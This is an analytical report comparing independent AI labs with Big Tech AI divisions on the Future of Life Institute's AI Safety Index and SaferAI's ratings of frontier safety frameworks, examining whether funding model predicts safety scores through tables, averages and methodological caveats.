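# What external AI safety ratings show about funding model and safety practice

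## What is the claim about funding, and which developers are on each side?

The funding-model hypothesis is that the way an AI developer is funded affects how much care it takes over safety. Independent labs have AI as their main business and are funded by outside investors and their own revenue. Big Tech divisions are AI units inside a large company whose other business, such as advertising or online retail, pays for them. An AI safety scorecard is a published rating of several developers against common safety criteria. The criteria include whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release and who inside the company can stop a launch. Scorecards mostly cover frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

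The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly scorecard from a US nonprofit. In the July 2026 edition, independent labs took both the top two and the bottom two of nine places. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, while DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. The AI divisions of Google, Meta and Alibaba came third, fourth and sixth. Being an independent lab therefore cannot by itself explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

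### Two versions of the hypothesis

One version of the claim favours Big Tech. A lab that must keep raising money or showing investors fast-growing revenue has a reason to release models early and to skimp on work that earns nothing, such as extra months of testing. A division of a profitable company can delay a release, because search advertising or cloud sales pay its researchers even if the next model is late.

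The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, comes close to making the first half of this argument. He thinks that in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which is a more direct source of pressure. Neither point shows that Anthropic has compromised on safety. The second half of the argument, that a division of Google or Meta uses its parent's money to be more careful, needs separate evidence.

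The opposite argument favours independent labs. A parent company is under pressure to add AI features to its products and protect its share price, and the head of its AI unit reports to executives who have other priorities. An independent lab can write its safety goals into its charter and give someone other than the shareholders the power to enforce them.

Anthropic makes this case for itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company presents the arrangement as a way to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust constrains the company very tightly. He thinks the founders can overrule it by voting together with employees, and that it looks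 like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. If he is right, the protection depends largely on the founders' willingness to keep to the charter.

The Index is slightly biased towards this second version. Its graders look at 37 separate items of evidence, called indicators, and one is whether a company's legal setup "includes enforceable commitments that prioritize safety over profit incentives". A lab with a charter like Anthropic's can earn credit on this indicator before anyone has seen the charter change a decision, while an AI unit inside an ordinary corporation is unlikely to earn as much. Part of Anthropic's lead may therefore come from its legal form itself.

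Both mechanisms could also work at once. If investors hurry the labs while product managers hurry the divisions, the two groups might have similar average scores even though funding matters a good deal to each. Similar scores would then show only that neither pressure was clearly stronger, and would not refute the hypothesis.

### Why outsiders rate developers

AI companies largely write their own safety rules. Most of the leading developers in the United States have published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. California's SB-53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give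 regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at the nonprofit SaferAI, give several reasons in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for having outsiders rate these frameworks. When one company commits to a measure, its competitors find it harder to call the measure impractical. Companies also respond to public ratings, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, and a detailed rating shows each company which gaps to close. Regulators, campaigners, business customers and investors can use the results too.

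Investors are among those readers, which complicates any test of the hypothesis. An independent lab that is about to raise money may publish more about its safety work to get a good score to show them. The need for funding would then raise the score without making the lab more careful. The raters have limited means of telling the difference. The Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some rated companies reject the exercise itself. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework does not suit how it develops models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

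### The developers and their owners

The Index grades nine developers and Stelling and colleagues grade twelve. Five appear in both, which leaves sixteen to classify. The two sources select companies differently, which affects the comparison. The Index picks companies mainly for the capability of their models, with at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Stelling and colleagues could rate only companies that had published a framework after promising one at the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Mistral and Z.ai had promised a framework but not published one, and DeepSeek had never promised one, so the SaferAI ratings exclude three of the weaker independent labs in the Index. They also exclude Alibaba, which is on the Big Tech side.

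| Developer | Owner | Main source of money | Group | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders hold most votes; Amazon and Google have large stakes | Investors and sales of model use | Independent lab | Both |
| OpenAI | Its original nonprofit, Microsoft and other investors | Investors and its own sales | Independent lab | Both |
| xAI | SpaceX, which absorbed it in 2026 | Investors, then SpaceX | Independent lab until then | Both |
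| Mistral | Founders and outside investors | Investors and its own sales | Independent lab | Index |
| DeepSeek | Founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Hedge-fund profits | Independent lab, with a poor fit | Index |
| Z.ai | Public shareholders since its stock listing | Investors and its own sales | Independent lab | Index |
| Cohere | Founders and outside investors | Investors and its own sales | Independent lab | SaferAI |
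| Magic | Founders and outside investors | Investors | Independent lab | SaferAI |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Search advertising and cloud services | Big Tech division | Both |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Advertising | Big Tech division | Both |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Group | Online retail and cloud services | Big Tech division | Index |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Big Tech division | SaferAI |
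| Amazon | Amazon | Online retail and cloud services | Big Tech division | SaferAI |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Computer chips | Big Tech division | SaferAI |
| Naver | Naver | Search, advertising and online shopping | Big Tech division | SaferAI |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi investors, some of them state-linked | Those investors and its own technology businesses | Neither | SaferAI |

G42 is hard to place in either group because AI is its main business, as at an independent lab, but much of its capital comes from investors close to a government, who may want things other than a quick return. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework, so G42's score is unreliable evidence about either group.

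### Big Tech money inside the independent labs

The split between developers is less clear when you look at who owns their shares. Amazon will own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's initial public offering, according to the amended November 2026 filing described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%, but an ownership cap that Amazon chose not to waive keeps it lower.

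Microsoft and Nvidia, also on the Big Tech side of the table, are among seven technology companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of that, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. Four of the seven Big Tech companies in the table therefore own part of Anthropic or have agreed to buy shares.

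These stakes do not give Amazon or Google control, since their shares carry no votes. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single special share. Investors can still exert pressure without votes, as Google can through its right to set revenue targets, and so can suppliers that a company depends on. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts the total of Anthropic's named contracts for computing power with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) and three other firms at roughly $637 billion.

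AI labs can also add to a large technology company's profits. *Google and Amazon's biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) covers the first three months of 2026, and neither company had sold its holding. This complicates the idea that a parent's separate business lets its AI division be patient, because part of Google's reported profit that quarter came from the rising value of Anthropic, an independent lab that competes with Google DeepMind.

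OpenAI's tie to Microsoft is older, but Microsoft's ownership stake is shrinking. It fell from about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that the restructuring also gave OpenAI's original nonprofit 26%. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI between July and September 2026, almost 11% of its total sales. That sum includes a share of OpenAI's revenue and payments for cloud services, and Microsoft does not say how much came from each.

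Anthropic and OpenAI are still not Big Tech divisions. A technology company that buys a minority stake is an outside investor, and no other company manages either lab. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind both receive Big Tech money, Anthropic through contracts and shares and Google DeepMind through its parent's budget. Any effect of funding on safety should therefore be harder to see in a comparison between them than if only one received such money.

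DeepSeek is also hard to classify. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set it up in 2023 and paid for it from the fund's trading profits. AI is DeepSeek's whole business and no large technology company owns it, so it is grouped with the independent labs. Yet it began with the kind of backing that the pro-Big Tech version of the hypothesis recommends, a patron with other income and no pressing need for the lab to earn any. It also had no parent company with consumer products to promote. Under either version, DeepSeek should have been fairly free to take care over safety, but it came second to last in the Index. One low score for a company that publishes no safety framework and works under Chinese regulation cannot refute the argument, but it does count against the idea that funding without pressure for quick returns is enough.

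### Labs that cover their costs and labs that live on investors

Few independent labs are self-funding, though people sometimes call them that. A self-funding lab covers its costs with revenue from customers. A lab that spends investors' money faster than it earns its own should face more of the pressure that the first version of the hypothesis describes.

Anthropic has only just begun to cover its costs. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first half of 2026 revenue rose to $16.29 billion and the operating loss shrank to $693 million. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the first in the six quarters that the filing shows. It reported a much larger loss of about $80.7 billion for the first half, but that consists mostly of accounting charges that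 arose because the company had become more valuable.

Anthropic still needs investors. A lab can cover this year's costs from sales and still depend on investors to fund its next generation of models. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash on hand. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the company's public offering and the accompanying private share sale could together raise up to $90.4 billion.

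The available figure for OpenAI's losses is a year old and indirect. Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI and includes that share of its profit or loss in its own accounts, booked a loss of $3.1 billion on the investment for July to September 2025. That implies OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in those three months, the figure given in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. A year later Microsoft booked a small gain on the investment. This does not show that OpenAI had begun to make money, because Microsoft can also record a paper gain when OpenAI sells new shares at a higher price.

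The dates of the evidence limit what the scorecards can show about self-funding. The Index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the end of Anthropic's first profitable quarter, and the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues rated dates from May 2025, in a year of heavy losses. Anthropic therefore ranked at the top of both ratings while it was funded mainly by investors. That is some evidence against the view that a lab funded mainly by investors must neglect safety, at least compared with its competitors. It is very little evidence of how a lab would behave if it had covered its costs with customer revenue for years.

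## How does the AI Safety Index grade developers, and which group scores higher?

Neither group scores consistently higher on the AI Safety Index. Independent labs had the higher average in December 2024 and Winter 2025, and Big Tech divisions did in Summer 2025 and Summer 2026. The two averages never differed by more than 0.27 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. In the latest edition, independent labs have the higher average if xAI counts as part of SpaceX, or if the comparison includes only US companies.

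### How reviewers arrive at a score

For the Summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute sorted the 37 indicators into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of current models for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, past incidents, military use |
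| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The quality of the company's published framework, including who is responsible for managing risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave, voluntary codes, incident reports, positions on AI laws |

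The staff then collected evidence on each company up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public: company policies, research papers, interviews, testimony to governments, press reports, results on outside safety tests, and model cards, the documents developers publish about a new model and how they tested it. On April 20 the staff also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about things they rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing policies and their testing of models that employees already use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Answering the survey can directly raise a company's score, because it is one of the 37 indicators.

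Seven reviewers, most of them university researchers in machine learning or AI governance, graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers also received summaries of Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice and new US state laws, so they could consider the rules each company works under. They knew which company they were grading, so a company's reputation may have influenced its grades.

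A reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain and does not grade the indicators separately. The Institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may give the most weight to a company's whistleblowing record and another to its legal structure. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, and they compare each company with a fixed standard, not with the other companies. The Institute converts the letters to points, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. A company's score for a domain is the average of the reviewers' points, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

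In the Winter 2025 edition, for example, for which the Future of Life Institute published numerical domain scores, Anthropic scored 3.18 for Risk Assessment, 2.43 for Current Harms, 2.65 for Safety Frameworks, 1.22 for Existential Safety, 2.82 for Governance & Accountability and 3.74 for Information Sharing. The average is 2.67, which is much closer to the 2.7 of a B- than to the 2.3 of a C+, but Anthropic's overall grade was a C+. The grades in all four editions are consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches, without rounding up.

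Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so if a reviewer weights the four equally, whistleblowing makes up an eighth of the overall score. All nine indicators of current harm, including the safety benchmarks and the record of incidents, together make up only slightly more, at a sixth.

The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed. In Winter 2025 it required at least three reviewers for each domain. An average of three grades can shift a lot when one reviewer changes their mind or leaves the panel.

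### The scores in four editions

Hardin (2024), in *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures*, announced the first edition of the AI Safety Index on December 11, 2024, with grades for six companies. New editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's website shows Summer 2026 as the current edition, so there are four sets of scores to compare. The first set, in the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), lists Z.ai under its older name, Zhipu AI.

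| Developer | Group | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent lab | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Z.ai | Independent lab | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | Independent lab (until 2026) | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Independent lab | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
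| Mistral | Independent lab | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Big Tech division | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Big Tech division | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| **Average, independent labs** | | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.66 | 1.21 |
| **Average, Big Tech divisions** | | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| **Group ahead** | | Independent by 0.23 | Big Tech by 0.02 | Independent by 0.27 | Big Tech by 0.19 |

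The Institute does not publish group averages. The averages in the table weight every developer in a group equally and group xAI with the independent labs throughout.

Anthropic came first in all four editions, at least 0.58 points ahead of Google DeepMind. OpenAI was behind Google DeepMind in the first edition and has been ahead of it since. Last place changed each time, going to Meta in December 2024, DeepSeek in Summer 2025, Alibaba in Winter 2025 and Mistral in Summer 2026. In every edition, the group with the last-placed company also had the lower average, as can happen when a group has only two or three members and one low score pulls the average down.

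The first edition's reviewers also thought that companies could not resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners on safety without independent oversight, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. They made this criticism of the rated companies generally, though they called Anthropic's governance and OpenAI's original governance promising. Their criticism therefore applies to both groups and gives no reason to expect one to score higher.

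### The averages depend on who is in the Index

Some of the changes in the averages happened because new companies joined. Six developers appear in all four editions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and xAI among the independent labs, and Google DeepMind and Meta among the Big Tech divisions. Among these six, the independent labs' average was higher by 0.23 in December 2024, 0.24 in Summer 2025 and 0.23 in Winter 2025. In Summer 2026, Big Tech moved ahead by 0.05, mainly because xAI's score fell by 0.52 and Meta's rose by 0.22.

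Big Tech's tiny lead in Summer 2025 came entirely from DeepSeek, which joined the index that year with a score of 0.37 and lowered the independent average from 1.65 to 1.39. Alibaba joined in Winter 2025 and lowered Big Tech's average from 1.59 to 1.39. Mistral joined in Summer 2026 and lowered the independent average again. Without Mistral, the two groups would have been nearly tied, at 1.39 and 1.40. The Institute began requiring at least one European company in that edition, so most of Big Tech's latest lead may come from that requirement.

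The independent labs' steady lead among the six long-standing companies is the best evidence for them in the Index, but it depends on Anthropic. Without Anthropic, the other three independent labs had a lower average than Google DeepMind and Meta in every edition, by 0.04, 0.09, 0.06 and about 0.40 points. Removing a group's best member is a harsh test, and Big Tech would also fall behind without Google DeepMind, because only Meta would remain and it scored below the independent average in every edition. With groups this small, comparing independent labs with Big Tech largely means comparing Anthropic with Google DeepMind.

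xAI is hard to classify in the Summer 2026 index. It is now part of SpaceX, so it fits the definition of a division, but it built its safety practices as an independent lab. It could reasonably be placed in either group or left out. The next table shows how several such choices change the averages, with the differences calculated before rounding.

| Who counts in Summer 2026 | Independent labs | Big Tech divisions | Group ahead |
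|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, xAI as an independent lab | 1.21 | 1.40 | Big Tech by 0.19 |
| All nine, xAI as a corporate division | 1.32 | 1.21 | Independent by 0.11 |
| Without xAI | 1.32 | 1.40 | Big Tech by 0.08 |
| Without Mistral | 1.39 | 1.40 | Big Tech by 0.01 |
| Without DeepSeek | 1.36 | 1.40 | Big Tech by 0.04 |
| US developers only | 1.86 | 1.67 | Independent by 0.20 |
| US developers only, xAI as a corporate division | 2.47 | 1.33 | Independent by 1.14 |
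| Chinese developers only | 0.68 | 0.87 | Big Tech by 0.20 |

The US rows compare companies that work under similar laws, counting Google DeepMind as American because of its parent company. The Future of Life Institute warned in Summer 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric". The method gives a lot of credit for self-governance and information sharing, which are less common in Chinese companies, partly because China already regulates generative AI. Leaving out the Chinese companies avoids that problem but leaves very few companies to compare. In the most lopsided row, the only independent companies are Anthropic and OpenAI.

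I would not read much into the 1.14-point lead in that row. A rocket company's purchase of xAI should not turn a near tie into strong evidence about funding. A division's score in its first months under a new owner is also weak grounds for predicting how that owner will fund it. The row is useful mainly as a warning about how much freedom anyone has in choosing a comparison.

### Differences within each group are much larger

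In Summer 2026, the independent labs scored from 0.33 to 2.66, a spread of 2.33 points, or about twelve times the difference between the group averages. The Big Tech divisions scored from 0.87 to 2.01, a spread of 1.14 points, or about six times that difference.

No independent lab scores close to the group's average of 1.21. Anthropic and OpenAI are more than a point above it, and the other four are at least 0.33 below it. Among the Big Tech developers, Meta's 1.32 is close to the group's average of 1.40, but Google DeepMind and Alibaba are each more than half a point from the average.

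Knowing how a developer is funded would have helped very little in guessing its score. In Summer 2026, the difference between the groups accounted for about 1% of the variance in scores, which measures how far scores lie from their average using squared distances. Differences among companies within the same group accounted for the other 99%. The groups' share was also below 5% in the other three editions.

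Comparing each independent lab with each Big Tech division gives a similar picture without relying on averages. In Summer 2026, the independent lab scored higher in seven of 18 pairs, including one in which Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87. The independent lab scored higher in 11 of 15 pairs in Winter 2025, five of ten in Summer 2025, and five of eight in December 2024.

The largest gap in the Index is between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the other companies. Reviewers see these three as well ahead, with Meta a step behind them in several domains. The leaders test their models for dangerous abilities, have fairly detailed safety frameworks and support outside safety research. Funding does not separate them from the others, because Anthropic and OpenAI are independent labs and Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet. However, the two independent labs have been ahead of Google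 DeepMind in every edition since Summer 2025. Comparing these three is fairer than comparing all nine companies, since they all build frontier models and have similar resources, but it includes only one Big Tech company.

### Neither group leads in every domain

An overall average could hide a consistent difference in one area. For example, Big Tech divisions might test their models more thoroughly while independent labs have better governance. The next table gives the independent labs' average minus the Big Tech average in each domain, so a negative number means Big Tech scored higher.

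| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (estimated from letters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | −0.39 | +0.35 | −0.32 |
| Current Harms | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| Safety Frameworks | −0.37 | +0.09 | −0.35 |
| Existential Safety | −0.17 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Governance & Accountability | +1.07 | +0.28 | −0.40 |
| Information Sharing | 0.00 | +0.96 | −0.10 |

The last column is less reliable than the others because the domain grades for Summer 2026 are letters without scores. The estimates use the lowest score that could have earned each letter. This matters most for an F, which covers any score from 0 to just under 0.7. The independent labs received 15 Fs out of 36 domain grades and the Big Tech divisions three out of 18, so the estimates probably make the independent labs look slightly worse than they were. With so many Fs, the group with the lower estimate could have scored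 higher in any of the six domains.

The independent labs led in governance by more than a point in Summer 2025, but that lead had apparently vanished a year later, partly because the Institute reorganised the domains. In Summer 2025 the governance domain included lobbying on AI laws. Reviewers marked down Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for lobbying against safety regulation, and gave credit to Anthropic and to xAI's chief executive for supporting some of it. In Winter 2025 the Institute moved companies' positions on regulation to the Information Sharing domain, where it also added three indicators about voluntary commitments.

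The independent labs' advantage shifted from governance to information sharing when the Institute moved one indicator between domains. Google DeepMind's scores changed as you would expect from that move, rising by 0.80 for governance and falling by 0.72 for information sharing. The move is probably not the only reason, because Google DeepMind had also given the Institute details of its whistleblowing policy for the first time. But a reader who saw only the domain scores might conclude that Google DeepMind had greatly improved its governance and become more secretive within five months, when much of the change may have come from moving the indicator.

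Information Sharing also accounts for more than half of the independent labs' overall lead in Winter 2025. Averaged over the other five domains, the lead shrinks from 0.27 to 0.14. Anthropic's 3.74 in Information Sharing was the highest score any company received in that edition. Meta's 0.85 was the lowest in the domain, partly because its leaders had publicly dismissed existential risk from AI. These scores reflect real differences in how open the companies are, not in how they test or control their models.

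Current Harms is the only domain in which the same group, Big Tech, was ahead in all three editions. Going by the letter grades, Big Tech was also slightly ahead there in December 2024. This deserves some attention because the domain covers test results, the handling of user data and, since Summer 2026, actual incidents, while most of the others cover policies and plans. However, the lead is small and depends partly on xAI, which has received an F in this domain twice in a row. Without xAI, the independent labs would have been ahead by 0.10 in Winter 2025. In Summer 2026, despite its parent company's money, Meta scored lower here than both Alibaba and Z.ai, and reviewers pointed to its record on children's safety.

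The Existential Safety grades are the least useful for comparing the two groups, because every company scores badly. The best grade in Summer 2026 was a D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of the nine companies received an F. Reviewers found that even the leaders had no explicit strategy for controlling the systems they hope to build. The leaders scored higher because they publish more relevant research and do more to support outside researchers.

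### Scores move a lot between editions

The nine developers' scores have changed 21 times from one edition to the next, by an average of 0.31 points up or down. That average is larger than the largest difference between the group averages in any edition, and ten of the 21 changes were also larger than that difference.

The method accounts for some of this. The first edition had 42 indicators, the second 33, the third 35 and the fourth 37. The panel had seven members, then six, then eight, then seven, and only four people served on all four panels. The Future of Life Institute lets reviewers weigh the evidence as they see fit, so replacing two or three of them can change a company's grades even if its practices stay the same.

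DeepSeek is the clearest case, scoring 0.37 in Summer 2025, 1.02 in Winter 2025 and 0.47 in Summer 2026. Reviewers assessed the same model, R1, in both 2025 editions, yet DeepSeek's Current Harms score almost doubled, from 0.85 to 1.67. Between those editions, the Institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack because it could not repeat them on newer models. DeepSeek had stood out in Summer 2025 for failing that kind of test. Its scores also rose from 0 to 1.74 for Information Sharing and from 0 to 1.00 for Risk Assessment, although reviewers were still telling it to publish basic evaluations of its models.

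The Winter 2025 panel also had new information about China. The Institute had added an explanation of Chinese regulation to the evidence to correct the bias it had admitted to, and Yi Zeng had joined the panel. DeepSeek had also made some progress: its employees had begun speaking more openly about severe risks, and the company had helped write safety standards. It is hard to know how much each of these changes contributed to the rise. The score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55 with the explanation of Chinese law still in place, which suggests that the middle panel graded unusually generously or the other two unusually harshly.

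This affects the comparison between the groups. The independent labs' average rose by 0.27 between Summer and Winter 2025, and DeepSeek and Z.ai contributed 0.23 of that. Z.ai earned some of its improvement by sharing more about its outside testing. But the only Chinese companies in the Summer 2025 edition were independent labs, so any correction in favour of Chinese companies raised only the independent average. Alibaba joined in the edition that introduced the correction, so there is no earlier score to show whether it benefited too.

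Anthropic's overall score fell by just 0.01 between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, but only because improvements in other domains made up for a drop of at least 0.48 in its Risk Assessment score, from 3.18 to below 2.7. Its safety framework grade rose from C+ to B-, although reviewers criticised the company for weakening its pause pledge. The higher grade could reflect only a small change in score, since the earlier score of 2.65 was 0.05 short of a B-.

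A small change in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in Summer 2026, though its score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers OpenAI from a B to a C, its overall score falls by about that much. The results text in the full report lists OpenAI's new grade as a C+, while the table beside it and the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary list it as a C. The C is almost certainly right, since a C+ requires at least 2.3.

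Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C for OpenAI, the same letter as for Google DeepMind, although their scores are 0.27 points apart. OpenAI's score had fallen only 0.03 points since the previous edition. Comparing the groups by letter would therefore hide the gap between the two companies and exaggerate OpenAI's decline.

Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is harder to attribute to changes in the panel or the indicators. It was 0.58, 0.88, 0.59 and 0.65 points in the four editions, always well above the average change of 0.31. Some reviewers took part in all four editions and probably brought the same opinions each time, so the editions are not independent tests. Still, the lead persisted despite new indicators and several new reviewers, so it needs an explanation, and funding is only one of the ways Anthropic differs from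 Google DeepMind.

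## What do SaferAI's ratings of twelve safety frameworks show?

In SaferAI's ratings, independent labs average 20% and Big Tech divisions 17%. The independent labs' average is higher only because of Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). The other three average 12%, while five of the six Big Tech divisions score at least 16%.

SaferAI's researchers now read only the companies' safety frameworks, so their ratings are narrower than the AI Safety Index's, though more detailed. The scores show which promises each kind of company has put in writing, including some that would be expensive to keep.

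### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues compare AI companies with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier SaferAI paper, which adapted risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. They call the benchmark aspirational and expected low scores from such a young industry.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score.

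| Dimension | What a good framework would contain |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | A list of known risks, a search for unknown ones, and step-by-step accounts of how a model could cause harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A limit on acceptable risk, and thresholds of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards |
| Risk treatment | Security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, controls in case the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, and continued monitoring |
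| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge them, audits, board oversight, whistleblowing and openness |

A framework scores 0% on a criterion if the company does not mention the subject, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. The values in between are 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. The researchers then take averages, weighting each criterion by how important they think it is.

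One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. SaferAI publishes a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so outsiders can check its judgments far more easily than the Index's confidential grades. However, SaferAI itself chose the criteria, set the weights and assigned the scores. The criteria also test whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good.

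One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company states, for every type of risk, how much harm it will accept. The company can give a number, such as a count of deaths, or describe a scenario. Meta scores 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent for each type of risk, including widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind scores 10%. It says its capability thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define the phrase, and it explicitly sets no limit for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

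SaferAI's July 2025 scores, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), show how much one such judgment can matter. The criterion on how well a company covers the risks known from research is worth 5% of the overall score, because it makes up half of a subgroup that makes up 40% of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total. Google DeepMind scored 25% on this criterion and Anthropic 50%. Raising Google DeepMind to Anthropic's level would have added 1.25 points to its overall score. Most criteria count for less, since the average weight of 65 criteria is about 1.5%.

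### The twelve scores

The table gives the scores from the revised version of Stelling and colleagues' paper. The group averages leave out G42.

| Developer | Group | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent lab | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | Neither | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
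| Meta | Big Tech division | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Big Tech division | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | Big Tech division | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | Independent lab (until 2026) | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Big Tech division | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | Independent lab | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
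| Naver | Big Tech division | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Independent lab | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| **Average, independent labs** | | 20% | 20% | 18% | 21% | 23% |
| **Average, Big Tech divisions** | | 17% | 14% | 16% | 20% | 19% |
| **Median of all twelve** | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| **Peer ceiling** | | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion. The paper's abstract still gives it as 51%, the result of using OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis instead of the 39% ceiling. With either figure, a company could score roughly three times the median by copying promises its competitors have already made.

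The independent labs have a higher average than Big Tech in all four dimensions, although the difference in risk treatment is less than a percentage point. This looks more consistent than their results in the Index, but the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, produce the lead each time. They beat the Big Tech average in every dimension, while the other three labs together always fall below it. In risk treatment, those three average 8%, compared with 20% for Big Tech.

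Other comparisons of the groups give no clear winner. The median independent lab scores 16% and the median Big Tech division 18%. If you pair each independent lab with each Big Tech division, the lab scores higher in 14 of the 30 pairs, the division scores higher in 15, and one pair is tied. The difference between the groups accounts for about 4% of the variance in scores, so a developer's funding predicts its SaferAI score little better than it predicts its score in the Index.

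| Who counts | Independent labs | Big Tech divisions | Group ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven developers that fit a group | 20.4% | 17.2% | Independent by 3.2 points |
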